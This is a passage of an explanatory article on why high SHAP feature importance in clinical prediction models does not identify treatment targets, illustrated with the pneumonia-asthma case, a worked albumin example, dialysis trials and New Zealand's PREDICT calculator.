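# Choosing clinical interventions from model explanations: why an important feature is not always a treatment target

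## What a model's explanation says and what a treatment decision needs

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's risk of a health outcome from recorded characteristics, such as age, blood pressure, smoking status, and blood test results. Statisticians call these characteristics features or predictors. A model is diagnostic if the outcome is a disease the patient may already have, and prognostic if it is a future event. QRISK3, an example in Dyer's *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* (2025), uses 21 predictors to estimate a British patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years.

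Some models are short enough to read, but many newer ones consist of hundreds of decision trees or thousands of numerical weights. Developers often explain these models with a list that ranks the features by their contribution to the patient's risk. A clinician who sees low serum albumin at the top of the list may well think of giving albumin, the main protein in blood plasma, whose level falls in many serious illnesses. The list is not evidence that this would help, partly because of how developers build such models.

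### Fitting a model to past patients

Developers fit a model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions differ as little as possible from those outcomes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, point out that a fitting procedure can do this without using any information about cause and effect. A feature improves the fit if it helps separate the patients who died from those who lived, whether it contributed to the deaths or was a by-product of whatever did.

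A model that predicts in-hospital death among heart-attack patients with diabetes shows how such models are usually built. In *Establishment and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for in-hospital mortality*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used the records of 969 such patients from an American intensive-care database, 161 of whom had died in hospital. They randomly assigned 70% of the patients to a training set and kept the rest for checking. Two automatic selection procedures cut 44 candidate variables to seven: heart rate, three measures of white blood cells, albumin, bilirubin and urea nitrogen. Zeng and colleagues then fitted seven kinds of model and preferred XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On 477 patients from a Chinese hospital, this model reached an area under the curve of 0.845, which means that,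 given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time.

All of this measures how well the model ranks patients who received usual care, and it provides no evidence about how raising a patient's albumin would affect them.

### What the clinician sees

*Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2025) describes a typical display, a web calculator for patients with bleeding in the brain. The clinician enters eight values, and the page shows the patient's predicted risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also shows a "force plot", in which red bars mark features that raise the predicted risk and blue bars mark features that lower it.

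Other systems calculate scores without anyone typing in data. One is version 2 of the sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, which uses 66 features and produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, and an alert appears when it passes a threshold that each health system chooses. The alert is meant to make the clinician consider starting treatment, so the prediction is closely tied to a treatment decision from the start.

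CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post by a British research hub for causal methods in health-care AI, discusses how the list of factors affects the clinician's thinking. Its example is a patient whom a model flags for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The clinician will naturally infer that sepsis made the pressure drop. This is plausible and may be true, but the explanation is not evidence for it. The explanation describes the model, and it describes the patient's illness only to the extent that the model has picked up something true about that illness.

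### Feature importance and the Shapley formula

Feature importance measures how much a model relies on a feature. Global importance covers all patients, and a common way to measure it is to shuffle a feature's values among them and record how much the model's accuracy drops. Individual importance covers a single patient, and the usual measure in medicine is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is based on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a prediction model, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

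The idea is easiest to follow as a process of disclosure. Somebody who knows nothing about the patient can only expect the average prediction. Now reveal the patient's features one at a time. Each new fact moves the expected prediction up or down, and by the time all the facts are out it has arrived at the model's actual output. How far a given feature moves it depends on what came before, so the method averages the movement over every possible order. In symbols, the SHAP value of feature i is

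φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The vertical bars count the members of a group. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction over patients who share this patient's values on the features in S. The right-hand bracket is thus the shift in expected prediction when feature i joins the group, and the left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the group S comes before i. The contributions add up: the average prediction plus all the SHAP values equals the prediction for this patient.

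*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives an example of such a sum. The SHAP values for its "Patient 22" total −0.1915 on the probability scale, so the model's prediction for this patient is about 19 percentage points below the average, or some 36% lower in relative terms. Analysts usually rank features globally by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over all patients. Zeng and colleagues produced their ranking this way, and albumin came first.

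Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley formula is the only additive way to divide a prediction among features that has three properties: the shares sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature count for more. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to cruder scores, but all three properties concern the model's output, not the patient's outcome.

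A SHAP value does not reliably show even how the model's own output would change if a feature had a different value. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) compares SHAP values for age with the change in prediction when only age varies. One plot of SHAP values looks stable but misrepresents that change, because the contributions of other features, such as chest pain on exercise, also depend on age. The two agree exactly when the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes on its own. A statement of how the output would differ if a feature had another value is called a counterfactual explanation, and it too is a statement about the model.

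### Observing and intervening

A model's explanation doesn't give the effect of an intervention, but causal inference has a notation for it, the "do" introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Write Y for the outcome and X for a feature. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome among patients found to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of the outcome if X were set to x in everyone and the rest of the body, and the rest of the hospital, responded as they would. The causal effect of a feature is the difference between two probabilities of this second kind, for example the risk of death under do(albumin = low) minus the risk under do(albumin = normal).

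In a randomised trial, the two kinds of probability are equal. Patients are assigned values of X at random, so the groups are alike in other respects and the observed difference in outcome is the effect of X. In hospital records, the value of X depends on doctors, patients and diseases, and is not random. Fitting a model to such records gives P(Y | X = x), and an explanation of the model divides that same quantity among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the general point that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference population, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

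### Five ways a predictor can be linked to an outcome

Epidemiologists draw their assumptions as causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) sets out five basic structures that matter when a predictor and an outcome appear together in a model.

| Structure | Medical example | What follows for treatment |
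|---|---|---|
| Cause: X → Y | LDL cholesterol contributes to heart disease | Lowering it prevents heart attacks |
| Reverse cause: Y → X | Sepsis lowers blood pressure | Raising the pressure does not remove the sepsis |
| Confounder: X ← C → Y | Diabetes leads to insulin prescriptions and to kidney disease | Stopping insulin leaves the kidneys no better off and harms the patient |
| Collider: X → S ← Y | Age and kidney disease both lead to hospital admission | Among inpatients, older people can appear to be at lower risk |
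| Mediator: X → M → Y | Smoking raises blood pressure, which damages the kidneys | Stopping smoking helps, even if a model that includes blood pressure gives smoking little weight |

The three kidney examples come from a simulation by Carriero and colleagues, so the true effects are known. Smoking, high blood pressure, age and diabetes affected kidney disease in the expected directions, and insulin had no effect. The researchers then restricted the data to hospital patients, left diabetes unrecorded, and fitted an XGBoost model to 20,000 of those patients. The model did well on 100,000 new cases, with an area under the curve of 0.80 and good calibration, meaning that its predicted risks matched the observed frequencies.

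Its SHAP plot was a poor guide to treatment. Insulin had no effect on the disease but ranked as the strongest predictor because it stood in for the missing diagnosis of diabetes. Smoking was a true cause but ranked last because it added little information once the model had blood pressure. Older age was associated with lower predicted risk, although it increased risk in the simulated population. This reversal occurred because the data included only inpatients, and young people are seldom hospitalized without a serious reason, such as kidney disease. None of this made the model's predictions defective for that hospital, and Carriero and colleagues therefore argue that an unexpected sign in an explanation is not a good reason to distrust the predictions.

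Estimating an effect from records requires choosing which other variables to take into account, and the diagram shows which. A path is a chain of variables connecting X to Y. Paths whose arrows all run forwards from X to Y carry the effect. "Back-door" paths, which start with an arrow into X, as in X ← C → Y, carry a spurious association unless something blocks them. Comparing only patients with the same value of C blocks this path. A path through a collider is already blocked, and comparing patients with the same value of the collider opens it.

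A valid adjustment set is a set of variables that does this job for a given X and Y. In the account of van Geloven and colleagues, the other predictors in a model form such a set if they remove all confounding, if none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and if the selection of patients has not introduced collider bias. When Z is a valid set, one can compute the effect of an intervention from observed frequencies:

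P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sum runs over the values z. It averages the risk at x within each stratum of Z, weighting each stratum by its share of the whole population, not its share of the patients who have x. The usual test for a valid set is Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires the set to block every back-door path and contain nothing that X causes. This criterion rejects some sets that give the right answer. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) gives a complete criterion that also admits those sets.

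The data alone cannot show whether either criterion is met. A collider may look just like a confounder in a table of correlations, as *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* explains using renal disease, which both smoking and pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy) can cause. Telling the two apart requires knowing, or assuming, which variable causes which. In a study by Röhrig and colleagues that Dyer recounts, older people with abnormal heart tracings were more often disabled, even after adjustment for age and sex. The association vanished when the researchers drew a causal diagram and adjusted for the ten variables it called for. Automatic stepwise selection on the same data left some confounding in place and pointed to a link between the tracings and disability. Many prediction models also get their features through automatic selection.

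Reading a whole ranking causally is also difficult because each feature needs its own adjustment set. An estimate of the full effect of smoking on the kidneys must leave out blood pressure, because smoking acts through it. But an estimate of the effect of blood pressure must include smoking, if smoking also harms the kidneys by another route. No single set of features works for both estimates. Carriero and colleagues conclude that the conditions for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable in a model. Epidemiologists call the error of reading every coefficient as an effect the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where medical papers usually report coefficients. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that measures of variable importance can lead readers to the same mistake.

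### A thousand patients and their albumin

A hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 patients. Of these, 400 are severely ill, and 40% of them die. The other 600 are less ill, and 5% of them die. Severe illness lowers albumin, but albumin itself has no effect on death. Albumin is low in 320 of the severely ill patients and 60 of the others.

| | Low albumin | Normal albumin | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 128 deaths in 320 (40%) | 32 in 80 (40%) | 160 in 400 (40%) |
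| Less ill | 3 in 60 (5%) | 27 in 540 (5%) | 30 in 600 (5%) |
| All | 131 in 380 (34.5%) | 59 in 620 (9.5%) | 190 in 1,000 (19%) |

In each of the first two rows, the risk is the same for low and normal albumin. In the bottom row, the risk is 34.5% with low albumin and 9.5% with normal albumin. A model that uses albumin alone, without information on severity, will learn these two figures. They are correct, since patients with low albumin do die at 3.6 times the rate of the others.

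The model's explanation is also right. With one feature, there is only one order in which to reveal features, so the SHAP value is 34.5 − 19, or +15.5 percentage points, for a low-albumin patient and −9.5 points for a patient with normal albumin. The global importance, which is the average size of these values over all 1,000 patients, is 11.8 points.

Now suppose that the hospital corrects every low albumin on admission. Severity is the only confounder here, so it makes a valid adjustment set, and the formula gives

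P(death | do(albumin = normal)) = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.19

The calculation for do(albumin = low) uses the same numbers and gives the same result, 190 deaths with the treatment and 190 without it. Of the 380 patients who receive the treatment, 131 die, as they would have without it.

However, entering the corrected albumin lowers the model's predicted risk of death for a treated patient from 34.5% to 9.5%, a drop of 25 percentage points. When run on the whole hospital after treatment, the model predicts about 95 deaths, half the true number. For a single low-albumin patient, albumin therefore has a SHAP value of 15.5 points, correcting it changes the model's output by 25 points, and the treatment effect is zero.

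Recording severity would improve the predictions. A model with both features would predict 40% for every severely ill patient and 5% for everyone else, and would ignore albumin. Yet the formula as Lundberg and Lee defined it can still give albumin credit. For a severely ill patient with low albumin, the expected prediction starts at 19%. If albumin is added first, the prediction rises to 34.5%, and severity then adds the last 5.5 points. If severity is added first, the prediction rises to 40%, and albumin adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives albumin +7.7 points and severity +13.3. (Another variant of SHAP, which treats the features as though they were unrelated, gives albumin zero here.) The arithmetic is correct, and albumin gets credit because the formula divides up information and a low albumin level carries information about how ill the patient is.

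Some real papers come close to this invented case. Zeng and colleagues found that predicted mortality fell as albumin rose and wrote that albumin "serves as a protective factor against mortality", although they present their model as an aid to sorting patients by risk, not as a sole basis for decisions. *Serum Albumin is Linearly and Negatively Associated With the Risk of All-cause and Cardiovascular Death* (2025), a study of patients with coronary heart disease, goes further and suggests that supplementing albumin might improve the outlook of those who lack it, but leaves the proof to further research. The suggestion may be worth testing, since albumin could have some effect of its own in real patients, whereas in the invented hospital it is assumed to have none. But the association would look the same without such an effect, and only another kind of evidence, ideally a trial, can show whether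 the effect exists.

### Three meanings of "important"

A feature can be important because it predicts the outcome, because someone can change it, or because changing it helps the patient. Medical language has conflated these meanings since long before SHAP plots existed. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, attribute much of the confusion to the term "risk factor", which covers both the predictors that show whom to target and the causes that show what to target. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 observational studies from the Lancet, BMJ and JAMA families of journals and found the term in 59 of them, sometimes for a factor merely associated with disease and sometimes for a target of intervention. Of the 58 studies that aimed to explain an outcome, three included a diagram of the assumed causal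 structure.

Model explanations are sometimes read as lists of treatment targets. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, credit SHAP with identifying "modifiable intraoperative targets". SHAP identifies features that a model relies on, but its formula contains no information about whether clinicians can modify a feature or whether doing so would change the outcome. By contrast, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), which presents a model of live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a feature's high SHAP importance is not evidence that modifying it would change the chance of a birth.

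The three meanings can easily differ in practice. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) cites a model for intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections in which the leading predictors were gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium. Staff cannot change a patient's age, but they adjust sedation and potassium every day, which makes those two predictors the most likely to mislead. Sicker patients tend to need more sedation, so sedation could predict a bad outcome without contributing to it. In the kidney simulation, by contrast, smoking ranked last but was the one habit worth changing.

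*From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) gives stricter definitions for heart disease and diabetes. A risk marker is anything statistically associated with later disease. A risk factor also lies on the causal pathway. A risk factor counts as a therapeutic target only if studies have found that deliberately changing it reduces heart attacks, strokes or other such events. LDL cholesterol meets all three definitions. There is genetic evidence that lipoprotein(a), a related particle in the blood, plays a causal role, but nobody has yet established that lowering it prevents heart attacks, so it is not a target on this definition. Requiring such evidence is reasonable because each treatment changes a feature in a particular way and has its own side effects. An infusion, a better diet and a cure for the underlying inflammation may all raise albumin, but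 there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on survival.

C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, predicts coronary disease but does not seem to cause it. The risk ratio is 1.33 for each standard deviation increase in the measured level, but Petroaie and colleagues report a ratio of 1.00 for people whose genes give them higher levels. If the protein caused the disease, people with slightly higher levels throughout life should have had more of it. Testing for the protein can still change treatment, because it helps identify people who benefit from a statin. Petroaie and colleagues call this the triage route to action, as opposed to the target route, and most of the newer markers they reviewed are useful only for triage. Evidence that statins work in such patients then justifies the treatment, whether or not the protein causes disease.

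## Pneumonia: asthma and kidney failure as apparent protection

Using predicted risk to choose who gets treatment can also go wrong, especially when a low predicted risk leads to less care. The best-known example is a set of models that predicted death from pneumonia, in which asthma appeared to protect patients.

### Deciding who could stay at home

In the 1990s a group in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their study, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables that might be related to survival, and the researchers used 9,847 of the patients to train eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network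 and a program that learns if-then rules.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules labelled patients low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a stated level. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of "low risk" patients to die, so Ambrosino and colleagues weighted wrong "low risk" labels more heavily than wrong "high risk" ones. With a weighting of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died.

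All of these patients had received hospital treatment, however, and the question was what would happen at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical, since some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested instead randomising which clinicians received the decision aid.

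*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study, included patients treated at home. Its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Five of the 394 (1.3%) died, had a severe complication or went into intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers again assumed that these patients would have fared the same at home. They cited a controlled trial of 1,743 patients, in which giving clinicians a mortality prediction reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That is reassuring about the average patient, but a small group could still do worse at home without changing the average much.

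### The asthma rule

The papers from 1995 and 1997 list asthma as a variable but describe no rule about it. The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. It reports that the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues write that this care was so effective that it brought their risk below the average. A hospital that sent them home because of their low risk would have withheld the care that lowered it.

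No hospital acted on the neural network's predictions. The network was the most accurate model, but nobody could interpret its weights. The team reasoned that it must have learned the asthma pattern too, which they knew how to correct, but they worried about similar patterns they could not find. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

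This caution probably reduced accuracy by less than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues give areas under the curve of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, which agree with the 2005 results. In the 2005 study, however, logistic regression reached 0.829 with 800 training patients and dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected variables. The rule learner, whose rules people could read, reached 0.851. On the older inpatient data, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

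### Was intensive care the reason?

The association between asthma and survival is well documented, but the explanation for it is an inference. Caruana and colleagues do not report how many of the patients with asthma went to intensive care, and admission to intensive care is not one of the 46 variables. Van Geloven and colleagues base their claim that the home-treatment assumption is false on this explanation, not on follow-up of asthma patients who stayed at home.

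Other studies suggest that intensive care is at most part of the reason. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers critically ill people with severe sepsis. Those with stable asthma still had a lower death rate over 28 days than those without asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Patients having an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care as patients without asthma, although the interval was wide (1.35 to 12). A yes-or-no variable for asthma combines these two groups.

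The association also appears in more recent hospital data. Consult QD's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* reports an adjusted odds ratio for death of 0.41 among Americans hospitalized in 2012 with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, gives 0.73 for those hospitalized.

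Several things besides intensive care could produce such figures. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* finds fewer hospital deaths among women with both asthma and chronic obstructive lung disease, and suggests they may have been less ill when admitted.

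These explanations lead to different decisions. If intensive care saved the patients with asthma, sending them home would be dangerous. If doctors admitted them with milder pneumonia than other people, some could have stayed at home safely. The predicted risk is the same in both cases. Caruana and colleagues write that people with asthma have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. That is a reasonable clinical judgement, but it cannot be tested with inpatient records.

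### Finding it again with a readable model

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients with a generalized additive model, or GAM, which gives each feature a curve of its own:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. A clinician can plot any curve to see how much each value of the feature adds to the predicted risk. The 2015 model also had ten terms for pairs of features, which a clinician can view as heat maps. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

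Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care also explained these two patterns, and recommended further investigation.

The chest pain finding may have a different explanation. The 1997 list of variables has no general history of chest pain, only pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that often comes with pneumonia. The lists otherwise match, which suggests that this is the same variable. If so, it records a symptom of the current illness rather than a chronic condition that would make doctors more cautious. The curve doesn't show what causes the pattern, so a slightly different label can make a different explanation seem obvious.

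An expert can easily correct the model's asthma curve by flattening it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana advises developers to keep such features in the model. If they delete asthma before fitting, the model can assign part of its effect to related features such as wheezing, which makes the pattern harder to see.

It is much harder to know what the new value should be. Setting the curve to zero gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient without it, and a positive value raises the predicted risk by whatever amount the expert chooses. For a decision about home treatment, the right value depends on how people with asthma fare at home, and the database contains nobody treated at home. The readable model exposed the problem, but the correction had to come from medical opinion. Caruana notes that the uncorrected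 model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, and the low predicted risk is correct for that purpose.

### Searching for the marks of treatment

Ten years later, Caruana and others reasoned that the distortions treatment causes in risk curves might reveal where doctors treat too late or too early. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), they fitted GAMs to the old pneumonia data and to three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. The versions span three decades and contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations. The researchers built the curves from many small decision trees, which can represent a sudden jump that a smoother method would blur. They fitted each model to 100 random resamples of the data to see how stable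 the curves were.

They then looked for two shapes. To test for a jump, they replaced the part of the curve around a threshold with a straight line and compared how well the two versions fitted the outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

Y stands for the patients' outcomes, X for their features, f for the original curve and f̃ for the version with the straight line. A large positive T means the data support the jump. To test for a reversal, the researchers looked for a place where the slope between neighbouring points changed sign. They counted only peaks, because a valley often marks a healthy range. The curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, has such a valley at about 1 mg/dL.

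In the pneumonia data, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease, after adjustment for the other recorded features. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, a 20% reduction in the odds gives a risk of 8.9%. This difference matters most near a cut-off. If the limit for home treatment were 1%, a patient with a predicted risk of 1.2% would go to hospital, but an otherwise identical patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 0.96% and could stay at home.

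Laboratory values and blood pressure had odd curves too.

| Feature | Data | Shape of the risk curve | Treatment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps up as pressure falls below 80 mmHg | Not examined |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Pneumonia | Climbs steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays flat to 80 | Not examined |
| Creatinine | Pneumonia | Falls above 5 mg/dL | Not examined |
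| Sodium | All three versions of MIMIC | Falls above 150 mEq/L | More water and electrolyte replacement |
| Creatinine | Newest version of MIMIC | Peaks between 3 and 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and at 6 mg/dL |

A sodium level above 145 mEq/L is abnormally high, and 150 is moderately high. Yet patients with levels above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this to doctors treating severe cases vigorously and mild cases too little.

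Some of the distortions faded over time, but the reversal for creatinine grew stronger. Urea nitrogen had a large effect on risk in the oldest version of MIMIC and a small one in the newest. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though one at 80 remained.

Data coding, as well as treatment, can produce an odd curve. The pneumonia database coded both normal and missing values as zero, and Caruana and colleagues found in 2015 that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120. The database's laboratory values were the most abnormal from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some of them may already reflect treatment. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can also create jumps. Their case that treatment explains the jumps is stronger for MIMIC, where changes in treatment coincide with the changes in risk.

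### How a treatment threshold bends the curve

Lengerich and colleagues used simulations to show how treatment can create these shapes. They combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a treatment threshold. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the risk of death without treatment rises from zero by five percentage points for each unit of some blood test. With treatment, the risk is 15% at every level. Treatment helps anyone above level 3, but the hospital's protocol starts it at level 5.

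| Level | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Observed risk, strict protocol | Observed risk, loose protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18.75% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% | 15% | 18.75% |
| 7 | 35% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Under the strict protocol, all patients at level 5 or above get the treatment and nobody below does. The observed risk climbs towards 25% just below level 5, then drops to 15%. Under the loose protocol, doctors treat a quarter of the patients at level 4, half at level 5, three quarters at level 6 and all of them at level 7. At level 5, the untreated half have a risk of 25% and the treated half have a risk of 15%, so the average is 20%. The observed risk now forms a smooth hump instead of a sudden drop, and patients at level 7 appear safer than patients at level 4 although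 they are more severely ill. Asthma works in much the same way if the diagnosis itself prompts the extra care.

The shape depends on how treatment lowers risk. If treatment lowered risk by a fixed ten points at every level, risk under the strict protocol would drop at level 5 and then rise again.

A sharp jump can be good evidence about treatment. Patients just below and just above level 5 are nearly alike except that one group gets treated, so the ten-point drop is a fair estimate of the benefit for patients at that level. Epidemiologists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it requires that nothing else relevant changes at level 5.

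The estimate does not extend to level 4. Under the strict protocol, nobody at level 4 gets the treatment, so the "risk if treated" in that row is an assumption. If complications made it 25% instead of 15%, treating those patients would kill some of them, but the observed curve would look the same. Under loose protocols, doctors treat some patients at level 4, but they choose them for a reason, often because they look sicker. The drop could even occur without any treatment effect if patients above level 5 differed from those below it in other ways.

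### Would earlier dialysis help?

Lengerich and colleagues take this step for creatinine. They ask whether fewer patients with levels between about 2.0 and 4.5 mg/dL would die if they more consistently received the treatment used at higher levels. They see an opportunity in wider use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock. They say that establishing a causal link will require prospective studies, but they cite none of the three best-known randomised trials of starting dialysis earlier, all available by 2020.

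The trials enrolled intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, which doctors grade in stages from 1 to 3. In stage 2, creatinine is two to three times the patient's usual level. In stage 3, it is at least three times that level, or at least 4 mg/dL. Low urine output can also place a patient in either stage. These stages cover much of the range that Lengerich and colleagues had in mind. Zarbock and colleagues ran ELAIN at one German centre, Gaudry and colleagues ran AKIKI in 31 French intensive-care units, and an international group ran STARRT-AKI in 15 countries.

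| Trial | Patients | Earlier start | Later start | Deaths, earlier against later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAIN (2016) | 231 | Within 8 hours of stage 2 | Within 12 hours of stage 3 | 39% against 55% at 90 days |
| AKIKI (2016) | 620 | At once, in stage 3 | Only if a stated complication appeared or low urine output persisted | 48.5% against 49.7% at 60 days |
| STARRT-AKI (2020) | About 2,900 | Within 12 hours of eligibility, in stage 2 or 3 | When a complication appeared or the injury persisted | 43.9% against 43.7% at 90 days |

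ELAIN supports the suggestion, but it was a small, single-hospital trial of mostly surgical patients. STARRT-AKI had more than ten times as many patients and found no difference in deaths. It also found that more survivors in the earlier group still needed dialysis after 90 days (10.4%, against 6.0% in the later group). On this evidence, routinely starting dialysis earlier does not save lives.

The trials also suggest why the curve was misleading. In AKIKI, about half of the patients assigned to wait never had dialysis, because their kidneys recovered or they died before they met the criteria. Starting early therefore exposes some people to a treatment they would not have needed, and dialysis has risks. Catheter-related bloodstream infections occurred in 10% of the early group and 5% of the group assigned to wait. The benefit of dialysis may be large at a creatinine of 7 mg/dL, but there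 is not necessarily a similar benefit at 3 mg/dL.

Differences between patients are a more likely reason than treatment for the low risk at very high creatinine. Lengerich and colleagues write that treatment has pushed this risk below that of patients with healthy levels, but dialysis does only part of the kidneys' work, and it is hard to see how it could leave someone better off than a person whose kidneys work. Some people with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and may be in intensive care for something less serious than sudden organ failure. Muscle produces creatinine, so frail patients with little muscle, who often do badly, tend to have lower levels than more muscular patients with equally poor kidney function.

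Lengerich and colleagues also attribute the low risk at high creatinine to closer monitoring, and they suspect that mild sodium excess gets too little treatment. The dialysis trials did not test either idea.

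## Blood pressure tablets and smoking: reading effects off a risk model

Unlike the pneumonia models, some risk models include treatment as an input. A clinician can enter the same patient twice, once on the treatment and once off it, and interpret the difference in predicted risk as the treatment's effect. When Van Geloven and colleagues did this with New Zealand's calculator for heart disease and stroke, blood pressure tablets appeared to increase the risk.

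### A calculator with a box for tablets

General practices in New Zealand use a calculator called PREDICT to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues fitted its equations to the records of 401,752 people aged 30 to 74 with no history of the disease (*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, 2018). Over an average of 4.2 years, 15,386 of them went to hospital with cardiovascular disease or died of it. The inputs include age, ethnicity, smoking, diabetes, systolic blood pressure (the higher figure in a reading) and the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Three more inputs record whether the patient takes drugs to lower blood pressure, lower cholesterol or prevent clots.

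The equation for women is

risk = 1 − 0.98317^exp(L)

L adds up the patient's values, each multiplied by a weight, and 0.98317 is the chance that a woman with L = 0 goes five years without an event. Taking blood pressure tablets adds this amount to L:

0.340 − 0.0043 × (systolic pressure − 129)

The tablets raise a woman's predicted risk at any pressure below about 208 mmHg, which covers practically every woman. At 129 mmHg, they multiply the predicted hazard, the rate at which events occur, by 1.40 for women and 1.34 for men.

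In their preprint, van Geloven and colleagues calculate the risk for a woman who smokes and has a systolic pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 1.1. Her five-year risk is 11% with the tablets box ticked and 8% without. A ratio of 1.1 is hardly realistic, since the average among women in the PREDICT data was 3.7. The published version uses a more typical patient, a 75-year-old smoker with the same pressure and a ratio of 3.5, whose risk is 15% on tablets and 11% off them. She is a year too old for the PREDICT data, but the equation gives the tablets the same weight at every age.

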